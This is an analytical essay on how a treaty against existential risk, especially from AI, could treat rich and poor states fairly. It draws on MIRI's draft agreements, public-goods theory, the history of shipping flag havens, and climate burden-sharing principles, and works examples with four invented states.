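# Equity between strong and weak states in a treaty on existential risk

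## What equity means between unequal states

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) defines it in much the same way and distinguishes it from a global catastrophic risk, which could plausibly kill a tenth or more of the world's population. The distinction matters when drafting a treaty because the survivors of a catastrophe can pay compensation, amend the rules and try again, but nobody is left to do so after an extinction.

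States look to treaties on existential risks because none can protect itself alone. A pathogen or an AI system released in one country can reach all the others. But the states that would be bound by such a treaty, called its Parties, differ enormously in wealth, technology and administrative capacity. The problem of equity is how far those differences should affect each Party's duties, the help it receives and its say over the rules.

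### Existing treaties and the gap on AI

International law covers some existential risks much better than others. Nuclear war is covered by the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1970 and a series of arms-control agreements between Washington and Moscow. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, including engineered pandemic agents, but it has no inspection system. When Rhodes and Kemp surveyed the field, around 2019, a three-person unit supported that convention, while the organisation that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention had about 500 staff and about €70 million a year. Climate change is covered by a framework convention of 1992 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. Rhodes and Kemp judge that neither has a dedicated mechanism for responding quickly to a tipping point, a threshold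 beyond which warming brings abrupt and lasting change. Asteroid impact has no treaty of its own, but space agencies and a UN committee share observations and study how to deflect an incoming object.

No binding treaty addresses existential risk from AI as such. The closest is the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Developments in late 2026 have not changed this. At a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks by the following year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. In November a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance, but the resolution is not a treaty (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). More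 than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency. However, the commentators Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argue that governments have yet to establish clear international red lines, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

Private researchers have written a handful of model texts. An early one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), has only one sentence on benefit-sharing, which commits the parties to collaborate on measures for it.

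The most detailed texts are two 2025 drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the MIRI book draft) appeared online with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (the MIRI report draft), by four members of MIRI's technical governance team (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Both drafts forbid Parties to build artificial superintelligence, which the book draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how much computation would produce such a system, both also ban steps towards it. The report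 draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps of a computation) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It allows concentrations of hardware more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, only in monitored facilities, and it restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence. In the book draft, MIRI's writers say they are not well versed in international law and call their numbers best guesses.

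### How unequal the states are

A ban on large training runs would apply to states with very unequal AI capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers in the United States and China build most of the most capable general-purpose models, while the risks reach every country. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) puts the American share of the world's data centres at almost half. That share is a rough proxy for AI computing power, which is probably more concentrated, because the count treats a modest server hall the same as a campus full of AI chips. China holds 69.7 per cent of AI patents and the United States 14.2 per cent, which leaves about 16 per cent for everyone else. Only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries have access to the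 internet, against 67 per cent worldwide. Okolo and Raji also cite a forecast that the cost of training a leading model will reach $1 billion by 2027.

Income per head differs even more, from over $80,000 a year in the United States to under $1,000 in Burundi and Malawi, a ratio of more than eighty to one.

In public health, by contrast, wealth alone does not separate prepared states from unprepared ones. The Global Health Security Index, a joint project of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit, rates countries on their capacity to prevent and contain outbreaks. Rhodes and Kemp report its finding that most countries lacked the basic health-system capacities for an epidemic. But the index also found that no country was fully prepared for one, and it found little evidence that most countries had tested the capacities they claimed.

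### Four differences that arguments run together

These figures measure different things, and arguments about what is fair often slide from one to another.

Power to cause the risk is a state's ability to bring about the catastrophe, through its own acts or those of people on its territory. It need not match the state's size. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the report draft notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Taiwan, which has no seat at the UN, therefore matters more to an AI treaty than many countries several times its size. This power can also spread over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 3⁴, or 81, in four years, so a project that needs 1,000 chips today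 would need about 12. If the trend held, states that cannot cause the catastrophe now would become able to just by keeping ordinary computers, which is one reason the report draft restricts research as well as hardware.

A wealthy country can pay a large share of a treaty's costs even if its own restraint would remove little of the present danger. France and Canada are rich and have firms that train general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues place those firms below the frontier, based on estimated computation. They call such countries AI middle powers. These countries have to govern models built elsewhere, by companies they can neither license nor tax.

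Administrative capacity, meaning the staff, laboratories, registries and courts that a state needs to carry out a duty, is harder to see in statistics. The MIRI report draft would require every signatory to create or empower an agency to enforce the research restrictions and document compliance, and would give signatories five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected breach. A government with a handful of engineers could miss that deadline in good faith. Writing demanding laws doesn't prove that a state has this capacity. Schwab and colleagues count the duties that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting for AI providers among the most demanding in their sample of twenty jurisdictions. But Okolo and Raji find that the Nigerian bill lacks the technical specifications to make its principles work, and report criticism of the Kenyan bill for weak enforcement. Funding builds capacity only slowly, because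 people take years to train and may then leave for better-paid jobs abroad.

Exposure to harm is the damage a state would suffer if prevention failed. Extinction would harm all states equally, so poor and low-lying countries cannot argue that they stand to lose most, an argument that carries great weight in climate talks. Exposure to lesser disasters is still unequal, since an outbreak that one country's health service contains will overwhelm another's. Exposure also affects which risks governments worry about. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* describes a sharp divide between developed and developing countries over what makes AI dangerous. The African Union's AI strategy, as Okolo and Raji summarise it, groups the risks under four headings, none of which is extinction: environmental damage, system-level faults such as bias, structural effects such as unemployment, and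 threats to African values. A delegation with these concerns may well regard a superintelligence treaty as other countries' priority and expect something in return for signing.

Four invented states help to keep these differences apart. All their figures are made up.

| State | Type | GDP | Population | GDP per head | Share of AI computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rich frontier state | $20 trillion | 300 million | about $66,700 | 80% |
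| B | Rich, no frontier work | $6 trillion | 100 million | $60,000 | 5% |
| C | Middle-income | $3.9 trillion | 500 million | $7,800 | 15% |
| D | Low-capacity state | $0.1 trillion | 100 million | $1,000 | none |

A frontier state hosts the most advanced and most dangerous version of the technology in question. A low-capacity state lacks the money, staff or equipment to carry out a duty it accepts. Fairness is hardest to settle between B and C. The average person in B has nearly eight times the income of the average person in C, yet C has three times B's computing power. B would carry more of the burden than C if negotiators distributed it by wealth, and less if they distributed it by power to cause the risk. Each state can call the rule it prefers fair. D is poor, has little administrative capacity and cannot at present cause the catastrophe, but its people would die in it along with those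 of the other three states.

### Sovereign equality, equity and CBDR

International law starts from sovereign equality, the rule that all states have the same legal standing, whatever their size or power. Traditionally, a treaty counted as just if its obligations were reciprocal, with each Party owing the others what they owed it. *Equity in Global Health Law* (2023), a policy brief from a workshop at King's College London, quotes the legal scholar Philippe Cullet on this point, alongside Anatole France's ironic remark about the majestic equality of laws that forbid rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges.

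The same duty can burden the four states very differently. Suppose a treaty requires each Party to run a licensing office at a cost of $100 million a year. That is 0.0005 per cent of GDP for A and 0.1 per cent for D, a burden two hundred times as large. An identical ban on large training runs would be harder on A, at least at first, because A would have to close down an industry that D does not have. D would lose the option of building one later, and that loss is much harder to value. Identical treatment can therefore be hard on strong states as well as weak ones, depending on the duty.

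Equity means treating states fairly by taking their relevant differences into account, rather than treating them identically. Treaties usually pursue it through differential treatment, which gives some Parties different duties, dates, standards or help. Neither has to conflict with sovereign equality, because states with equal standing can freely agree to unequal terms.

The best-known version of equity between unequal states is common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), the principle that all states share a duty to protect something but owe different contributions. It took its present form in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's Earth Summit in June 1992, and the climate convention of the same year includes it. The Declaration asks more of developed countries on the grounds that they had put more pressure on the global environment and had more technology and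 money. The principle has had critics ever since, including the legal scholar Christopher Stone, who objected in 2004 that every agreement differentiates in some way, so the word "differentiated" by itself settles very little.

The two grounds for asking more of some states, contribution and capability, do not always apply together to existential risk. Nobody contributed to an asteroid, so only capability can justify a larger share of the cost of deflecting it. With AI, the feared harm has not happened, so there is no past damage to divide up in the way that negotiators can divide up a century of emissions. State A's 80 per cent of computing power indicates that it could cause a catastrophe, but A could fairly say that it has not yet caused one. D could reply that A has been profiting from putting D's population at risk without D's consent. D's reply seems stronger, but it is a claim about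 imposing risk, and a treaty that borrowed CBDR's language about historical responsibility unchanged would not quite express it.

### A principle without a settled meaning

D's lawyers would have little to support their case if they relied on equity alone. Equity is a recognised general principle of international law, but it lacks "a precise and defined meaning", according to *Equity in Global Health Law*. That brief came out of a workshop held while member states of the World Health Organization were negotiating the pandemic treaty they adopted in 2025. The states had promised from the start to ground the treaty in equity, and specialists from several branches of law tried to establish what that promise would require. They concluded that a single definition was close to impossible and that it was more useful to ask what purpose equity serves in a given setting.

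The meaning of equity depends heavily on the legal setting, and it does not always favour the weaker side. In English law, equity lets a court refuse to enforce a bargain if one side exploited the other's serious weakness and the resulting deal was oppressive. In a 1969 ruling on maritime boundaries, the International Court of Justice held that it was applying a rule of law that called for equitable principles, not equity as abstract justice. Investment treaties promise foreign investors "fair and equitable treatment", and tribunals applying that standard have at times protected the investor, the stronger party, at the expense of local communities.

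Provisions for weaker states work better when their terms are precise. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property exempts the least developed countries from its patent rules for medicines until 2033 and from most of its other requirements until 2034, and governments can rely on those dates. The agreement also obliges developed countries to encourage the transfer of technology to the least developed, but what they must do is unclear, and the provision has had little effect.

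A vague equity clause would be counterproductive in a treaty on existential risk. If the text said only that the training limit applies "in accordance with equity", C could argue that it may exceed the limit until it catches up with A, and nothing in current law would clearly refute that argument.

Equity can apply to outcomes, meaning how money, duties, exemptions and access to technology are distributed, and to procedure, meaning who makes the decisions. The negotiation of the Council of Europe's AI convention fell far short on procedure. According to Schwab and colleagues, eleven states from outside the Council took part. Five were from Latin America, the others were high-income members of the OECD, and none were from Africa or from South or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final. The two MIRI drafts also differ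 on procedure. The book draft gives every Party a vote in a general conference, while the report draft starts with an executive council of two, the United States and China.

Neither kind of fairness guarantees the other. If A wrote the treaty alone and paid all of D's costs, D would benefit until A's legislature cut the budget, and D would have no vote to object with. If D had an equal vote but no money for staff, its delegates would vote on technical annexes that nobody at home had been able to read.

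## Which duties have to be the same for every state

To decide which duties must be the same for every state, the drafter can check whether relaxing a duty for just one state could lead to a catastrophe that kills everyone. If it could, it is a core duty, and every Party has to meet it. The rest are supporting duties, such as paying, reporting or helping other states, and these can safely be lighter for some states than for others.

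### Three ways in which states' efforts combine

The question comes from the economics of public goods. A public good, such as protection from extinction, benefits everyone, including those who do not pay for it, and one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others. Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good was the sum of what each member of a community contributed. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Jack Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that other rules matter in practice. Sometimes the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides (the weakest-link rule), and sometimes it gets as much as its largest contributor provides (the best-shot rule).

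Suppose the four invented states make efforts of 10 (A), 6 (B), 4 (C) and 1 (D). If D is exempted and stops contributing, the sum drops from 21 to 20, the maximum stays at 10 and the minimum falls from 1 to zero. The world then loses about 5 per cent of its protection under the sum rule, none under the best-shot rule and all of it under the weakest-link rule.

Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot problem, because one successful mission would save everybody. In "Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods", published in *Resources*, the economist Scott Barrett imagines astronomers discovering that a huge asteroid will hit the Earth in 25 years. He argues that a single country would find it worthwhile to pay for the whole mission. Hirshleifer, considering best-shot problems in general, finds that undersupply is worse in them than in ordinary problems, where everyone's contributions are added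 together. The two views are compatible. A rich state facing its own extinction has no reason to wait for others to act, but it may well wait if the work is dull and the payoff distant, as with funding survey telescopes.

Inequality between states is an advantage here. Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) lists asymmetries among countries as something that makes public goods easier to supply. An asteroid treaty could therefore leave the launch to A, with no contribution from D. But it would still have to ban every state from pushing an asteroid towards the Earth, because a rocket that can deflect one away can also do the reverse. That ban is a core duty, even though the mission is a best-shot problem. Since one risk can contain several kinds of problem, the drafter has to decide for each duty whether it must be the same for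 every state.

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is a problem of summed effort, because the climate depends on the total and a tonne from D does the same damage as a tonne from A. If the world has to cut 100 units and D's share would have been 2, the others can cut 2 more and the climate will be no worse off. States can therefore have very different targets, provided that these add up to the required cut and that polluting industries do not move to the exempted states, as Barrett warned they would if only a few countries acted. A very large emitter is harder to exempt, because the others may be unable to make up the difference.

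Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem. When the global campaign began, the disease killed more than a million people a year, nearly all of them in poor countries. Rich countries also gained, because they could stop using a costly and sometimes dangerous vaccine. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. Barrett writes that the disease would still exist if health workers had not isolated that patient and vaccinated his contacts. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and Barrett thinks an attempt at eradication today would have a good chance of failing. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods adds that success may have depended on a break in Sudan's long civil war, which the World Health Organization had no authority to bring about.

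The virus had to stop spreading in every country, including Somalia, but Somalia did not have to finance the campaign or manufacture the vaccine. Foreign staff could do much of the work there with foreign money. In a weakest-link problem, therefore, the outcome has to be achieved in every state, but states can divide the funding and the work in almost any way.

### Why a ban is harder than eradication

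A ban on a technology that one actor could use to destroy everyone resembles disease eradication, because a single failure can defeat either one. Vision of Earth's *Cooperate or perish* puts biological weapons research in this class, on the grounds that research in one country could threaten humanity. The match is imperfect, however, and Barrett's book on global public goods, *Why cooperate?* (2007), covers mutual restraint and weakest links in separate chapters.

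Hirshleifer found that undersupply is much milder under the weakest-link rule than under the summed rule, because a member who shirks reduces its own protection along with everyone else's. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) supports this with laboratory experiments in which players chose their contributions in turn: free riding was lowest in weakest-link games and highest in best-shot games. The finding is reassuring about smallpox, since no health ministry gains from an outbreak among its own people, but less so about AI, because a government that doubts the danger, or trusts its own engineers to control what they build, may expect to gain a great deal by breaking the ban while others keep it. Hirshleifer's result applies to a ban only to the extent that governments believe a breach would kill their own citizens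 too.

The draft MIRI report by Scher and colleagues gives rough estimates of what partial restraint would achieve. If the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China without worldwide enforcement would probably hold for a couple of years, until the next developer reached the same point. On these estimates, a treaty that bound those two countries and exempted all other states would only gain time.

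The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme version of the problem in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but there might be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a world where anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Among billions of people, a few would want to use one, and ordinary policing would not catch them all. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance.

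In Bostrom's example, a country without effective police would endanger all the others, however peaceful its government. The treaty would then have to require the hardest administrative work from the states least able to do it. Nobody knows whether a technology like the one in his example is possible. For now, training the most advanced AI systems takes large numbers of specialised chips, so few groups could do it.

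### What one exemption does to the total risk

Some simple arithmetic shows how much one exemption can matter. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the chance that each state brings about the catastrophe in a given year, whether by its own acts or by failing to stop someone on its territory. The world gets through the year only if every state avoids disaster. If the chances are independent, the probability of that is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ), and the total risk is what remains:

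total risk = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

If each of the four states has a risk of 0.1 per cent a year under a universal ban, the total risk is 1 − 0.999⁴, or about 0.40 per cent. Suppose the treaty exempts D from the ban because it is poor, and developers move there to escape the rules, raising D's risk to 2 per cent. The total becomes 1 − (0.999³ × 0.98), or about 2.29 per cent, nearly six times as high. If the treaty exempts D only from paying its share of the budget, and others cover the gap, D's risk stays at 0.1 per cent and the total stays at about 0.40 per cent.

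The difference grows with time, and Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might have to last for decades. Over thirty years, a risk of 0.40 per cent a year adds up to about 11 per cent, while 2.29 per cent a year adds up to about 50 per cent. Even if A, B and C reduced their own risks to zero, the 2 per cent annual risk in D would remain.

Independence is a strong assumption, because one leaked algorithm could make disaster more likely in all four states at once. But the conclusion does not depend on it much. However the risks are related, the total must be at least the largest single risk and at most the sum of them all. With D at 2 per cent, that puts it between 2 and 2.3 per cent. Even if A's risk falls because developers have moved from there to D, the total is still at least five times what it was originally, because D's risk alone is 2 per cent.

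The jump from 0.1 to 2 per cent is the key assumption, because exempting D would do little harm if it stayed as harmless as it is today. But an exemption can turn D into a haven state, one that attracts a restricted activity because its rules or enforcement are weaker. This answers a critic of uniform rules who reasonably asks why a country with no AI computing would become the most dangerous place on Earth.

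### How small states became shipping havens

Merchant shipping shows that this can happen on a large scale. A ship on the high seas is subject mainly to the law of the state whose flag it flies, and each state decides which ships may fly its flag. In the 1920s American owners began moving ships to Panama's register, partly to serve alcohol to passengers during Prohibition and partly to avoid American wages and labour rules. Liberia opened its own register in the late 1940s. In recent years the registers of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have together accounted for more than 40 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage, although few of the owners live in those countries.

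Poverty and a small civil service did not prevent this, because private companies based in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshallese registers for those governments. A state like D could do the same with AI licences, hiring foreign managers and collecting fees that would be valuable to its treasury even if they were trivial to the developers. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define the term, and the requirement has done little to slow the trade in registrations.

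Other states eventually worked around the problem. In 1978 the Amoco Cadiz, a Liberian-flagged tanker, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. In 1982 Western European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain any that fell short of international standards, whatever flag they flew. The main convention on pollution from ships also requires its Parties to treat the ships of non-members no more favourably than those of members.

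The case supports only part of the argument for uniform bans. It is good evidence that a mobile industry will move to a country with few resources of its own, but much weaker evidence that the move must multiply the danger by twenty. Owners chose these flags for low taxes and cheap crews at least as much as for lax safety, and some of the big open registers now do well in port inspections. An AI haven could be harder to police than a shipping one, because a trained model can cross a border as a file, while a dangerous ship eventually has to enter a port where it can be inspected. But an AI haven would have to import its chips, which very few firms can make.

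A state could be a haven for AI by hosting only part of a project. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Their draft forbids Parties to fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research, so that each of the three states would be in breach for its own part.

### Testing the duties in the MIRI report draft

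The numerical limits in the report draft are the same for every Party, and the limit on chips reinforces the limits on computation. At realistic but optimistic efficiency, the 16 H100s that the draft allows outside monitored sites would take 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations and two years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10²⁴.

The draft also sets a stricter limit of 10²³ operations for further training of models that already existed when the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and many of these are free to download. They can't be recalled, so the limit is meant to stop people from improving them substantially. It matters for D, which has no frontier developers but can download a capable model as easily as anyone else.

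Seven of the draft's duties come out as follows if the treaty relaxes each of them for D alone.

| Duty | What relaxing it for D would do | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| No training above 10²⁴ operations | Developers could train dangerous systems in D | Core |
| Approval and monitoring from 10²² | A run could pass 10²⁴ before anyone noticed | Core |
| Larger clusters only in monitored sites | D could fill with hidden hardware | Core |
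| No research that makes training much cheaper | Results published in D would raise the risk everywhere | Core |
| Updating the chip register every 90 days | With 180 days, little, if D has few clusters | Supporting |
| Clarifying a suspected breach within 5 days | With 15 days, little, if inspectors can enter meanwhile | Supporting |
| Paying towards the budget | Nothing, if others cover the gap | Supporting |

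The research ban is the least obvious of the core duties, but it has to apply to every state because an algorithm that halves the cost of training does so in every country. Such an algorithm would raise all four terms in the risk formula at once. A few papers from a country's universities could therefore do harm even if nobody in that country owns the chips to use them.

Many duties have a core that must be the same for every state and a supporting part that can vary. D could update its register twice a year instead of four times, but if it kept no register at all, nobody could check whether the ban on hidden clusters was working. It could have more time to answer a letter, but not the right to turn inspectors away. The drafter should ask whether the specific concession proposed is acceptable, since asking whether "reporting" or "inspection" in general may vary will produce a misleading answer.

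A core duty sets a minimum, so the treaty can be stricter with some states than with others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues warn in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that calling AI safety everyone's responsibility must not weaken the accountability of the leading developers and states. The report draft partly meets this concern by allowing different verification methods at different sites. Scher and colleagues expect that data centres which once trained frontier models may need closer monitoring, but they also admit that different inspection rules could damage the agreement if Parties thought them unfair. The draft already treats states unequally on funding, since only members of its executive council contribute to the regular budget.

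### How poorer states come into range

An exemption that looks safe when the treaty is signed may not stay safe. If computing needs fall threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take fewer than 10²² after about 4.2 years. If they fall sixfold a year, it would take about 2.6 years to reach that point.

By then, the largest cluster that the draft allows outside monitored sites could train such a model in about a week. At 2025 prices that cluster costs $500,000, or 0.0005 per cent of D's GDP. A single rich resident could buy it, however poor D's government is. So D's poverty, which makes an exemption look safe today, would no longer prevent someone there from training such a model.

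These dates depend on the threefold figure, which is a historical average for language models, and progress is uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. That equals nearly two years of average progress. It is also uncertain how much danger the erosion would bring, because nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take. To leave a margin of safety, the draft sets its limit at 10²⁴, slightly below what developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. That margin shrinks as the computation needed falls, and nobody can say when it will run out.

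Proposals for AI treaties start from very different limits. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, that ten-thousandfold range amounts to more than eight years of progress, so the starting point matters about as much as the rate of decline. All such limits need regular revision. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* provides for a review in Geneva at least once a year. Some researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues cite would revise thresholds every couple of months.

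The report draft responds with a research ban, meant to stop the requirement from falling, and a technical body that can lower the limits at once in an emergency. An emergency change can stand for thirty days before the executive council has to approve it. Lower limits would be much harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Each reduction therefore moves work from satellites and intelligence agencies, which A has, to customs officers and local police, whom D would have to train and pay. D would take on this work just as the falling requirement made it possible to build dangerous AI there.

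### Whether the same ban is fair to unequal states

The objection to identical rules is that they burden strong and weak states unequally. Blomquist and colleagues apply a version of this objection to development, arguing that safety requirements should not unduly restrict the use of AI against poverty or prolong old inequities between countries. The usual reply is that a ban places little burden on a state that does not have the technology.

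The reply works fairly well for D. D's people can keep using existing models, and the draft expressly permits research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. Its technical body can also authorise training above 10²⁴ operations for uses it judges safe. D would still have to set up an agency to enforce the research ban, which is costly for a poor government, but other states can pay for the agency without weakening any limit.

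For C the reply is much less convincing. With its 15 per cent of the world's AI computing, C could plausibly have become a frontier state within a decade, a prospect it would give up under the draft. It could not develop better AI chips, because the research ban covers chip design and fabrication. It could import chip-making equipment only if every member of the executive council agreed, after weighing the risk that C would misuse it or leave the agreement.

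Suppose, for illustration, that unrestricted AI would have added half a percentage point to C's growth each year for ten years. C's economy would then have been about 5 per cent larger, which at its present size is roughly $200 billion a year, or $400 for each inhabitant. This forgone income would not appear in any budget, but it could easily exceed everything C pays towards running the treaty. C would also complain that the ban preserves the leading states' advantage.

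A defender of the ban can answer that C might not have survived to receive the gains it is counting. If superintelligence would kill everyone, the path to it was not worth $200 billion a year to C or anyone else. This is a strong answer to a government that is nearly certain of the premise, as MIRI's researchers are. But many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent, according to Scher and colleagues. A government that agreed with them could want the ban very much, since it too would bear that risk, and still believe that it was probably giving up something real. How much C has lost depends on how likely the danger is, and C and A may never agree about that.

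None of this makes it safer to exempt C. C is far closer to the frontier than D, so allowing it to catch up would probably raise its risk further. If its risk rose to 5 per cent a year, the total for the four states would be about 5.3 per cent, and C's own citizens would be exposed to all of it. C has a good claim to compensation, which it can pursue through the supporting duties. It could pay a smaller share of the treaty's costs than its computing power would suggest, or receive more in return for its restraint.

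## How to divide the costs

For a state like C, the largest cost of an AI treaty would be the growth it gives up. The treaty would also need an agency with inspectors, technicians and lawyers. Their salaries are a much smaller expense, but the Parties have to split them every year according to some principle. Suppose the agency of the four invented states costs $1 billion a year. The table shows five ways to divide that sum, in millions of dollars.

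| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amount per state | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Equal amount per inhabitant | 300 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Share of AI computing | 800 | 50 | 150 | 0 |
| Share of GDP | 667 | 200 | 130 | 3 |
| Share of national income above $7,500 a head | 767 | 227 | 6 | 0 |

Under every method except the two equal ones, A pays at least two-thirds and D pays almost nothing. The main difference is in how much B and C pay. Philosophers and lawyers developed most of the arguments for these methods in the debate on climate change, and some of those arguments depend on features of climate change that existential risks lack.

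### Paying for the risk one creates

Dividing the costs according to computing power follows the rule that people should clean up their own mess. Shue applies this rule to states in *Global environment and international inequality* (1999). He argues that a state takes an unfair advantage when it profits by imposing costs on others without their consent. The others may then demand that it carry extra burdens in future, at least as large as the advantage it took. Shue was thinking of the industrial countries, which grew rich while damaging a shared atmosphere. His principle is stronger than the "polluter pays" rule that the OECD adopted in 1974, which only requires producers to include the costs of future pollution in their prices.

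Rich countries have objected that nobody knew what carbon dioxide would do. Shue replies that ignorance rules out punishment, such as double damages, but not responsibility. Someone who breaks something by accident still has no right to order a bystander to repair it. Another objection is that people alive today did not run nineteenth-century factories. Shue answers that emissions continued long after their effects were known, and that a child born in Belgium in 1975 inherited the advantages of industry while one born in Bangladesh did not.

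These replies all assume that damage has occurred. Vanderheiden's *Globalizing Responsibility for Climate Change* separates the costs of limiting climate change from the costs of protecting or compensating its victims. He would divide the costs of protection and compensation by responsibility for past emissions, and the costs of limiting climate change by distributive justice, without regard to past emissions. A treaty against extinction covers only the costs of prevention, since there would be nobody left to compensate. Under Vanderheiden's scheme, A's record of building AI would therefore not determine its share.

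D's complaint that A is putting D's people at risk can still support a principle of contribution, since imposing a risk seems wrong even if nobody is hurt, as when a driver speeds past a school. If A's laboratories created a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the expected loss in D alone would be a million lives. Even at $10,000 per life, that is $10 billion, ten times the agency's yearly budget. D therefore has a strong case that A should pay, but the argument does not produce a usable figure, because it implies that A owes far more than the whole bill.

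Once the treaty is in force, A can reasonably object to paying 80 per cent of the cost of the ban, because it has closed its dangerous projects and is obeying the rules. The most convincing response is that A still has most of the chips. Its data centres could be used for dangerous training again, so most of the inspectors' work takes place there. The charge therefore resembles an inspection fee, which A can owe without having done anything wrong.

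However, states declare their own chips, so charging by computing power would let them lower their bills by declaring fewer than they have. If C hid a third of its chips, its share of the declared total would fall from 15 to about 10.5 per cent, and its payment from $150 million to $105 million. That is a small saving for a government, but it rewards states for hiding what the inspectors most need to find.

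### Paying what one can afford

Shue's second principle is that when several parties are obliged to contribute to a common endeavour, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. He gives the example of three people with incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900. If each pays a third, the richer two are left with $6,000 and $2,000, but the poorest is left with $600 in a place where survival costs $750. An identical rate is unfair because it ignores how much each person has left.

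Critics say that charging the rich at higher rates discourages people from becoming rich. Shue answers that people need an incentive to produce more, but it need not be unlimited. The objection hardly matters for a treaty budget, because A's $667 million is about 0.003 per cent of its GDP, and no government would hold back its economy to avoid so small a charge.

It is harder to explain why a rich state that did not cause the danger should owe anything. The philosopher Simon Caney compares this to a dinner at which someone falls ill. Those nearby who can help should do so, even though they did not cause the illness. Kingston (2021), in *International Law as a Basis for a Feasible Ability-to-pay Principle*, shares the intuition but doubts that it will persuade voters and officials who see states as competitors. He would apply ability to pay only to goals that states have already agreed to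 pursue together. This suits a treaty, because each Party accepts the goal by joining. But it does not help the Parties if B stays outside the treaty and benefits from the protection without paying.

Some philosophers apply the ability-to-pay principle only to costs that they cannot fairly assign to a polluter. Kingston's examples are the costs of emissions by people now dead, by people who could not have known the effects, and by poor people who had to emit to survive. McLaughlin (2019), in *Climate Change Burden Sharing*, instead makes ability to pay the basis for dividing climate costs, partly because it can stand in for historical responsibility.

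A state's wealth is a poor measure of its responsibility for the danger from AI. B has 20 per cent of the four states' GDP but only 5 per cent of their computing, so it would owe four times as much if costs were divided by GDP rather than by computing. Shue found that all his principles led to the same practical conclusion about the environment, that wealthy industrial states should bear the costs at first. Applied to AI, the principles still lead to the same conclusion about A and D, but not about B, which is wealthy and has done little to create the danger.

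### A protected minimum, and why C's bill varies so much

Shue also argues that where some people have far more than enough, it is unfair to ask those who lack essentials to bear even the costs of their own cooperation. He compares this to asking a starving man to stop looking for food and mend the leak in someone else's roof. The comparison is weaker for extinction, which would kill D's people too. But a government whose citizens lack clean water can reasonably attend to that first, even if it believes the warnings about AI. Under Shue's principle, D would then owe nothing, and other states would also have to pay for its licensing office through the kind of compliance fund discussed later.

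The Greenhouse Development Rights framework, which Paul Baer and colleagues set out in 2008, applies the idea of a protected minimum to climate costs. It measures a country's capacity to pay by counting only income above a development threshold of $7,500 per person per year. This threshold is somewhat above a global poverty line, so people still escaping poverty add nothing to their country's bill. The framework combines capacity with responsibility for emissions, which also excludes emissions from consumption below the threshold.

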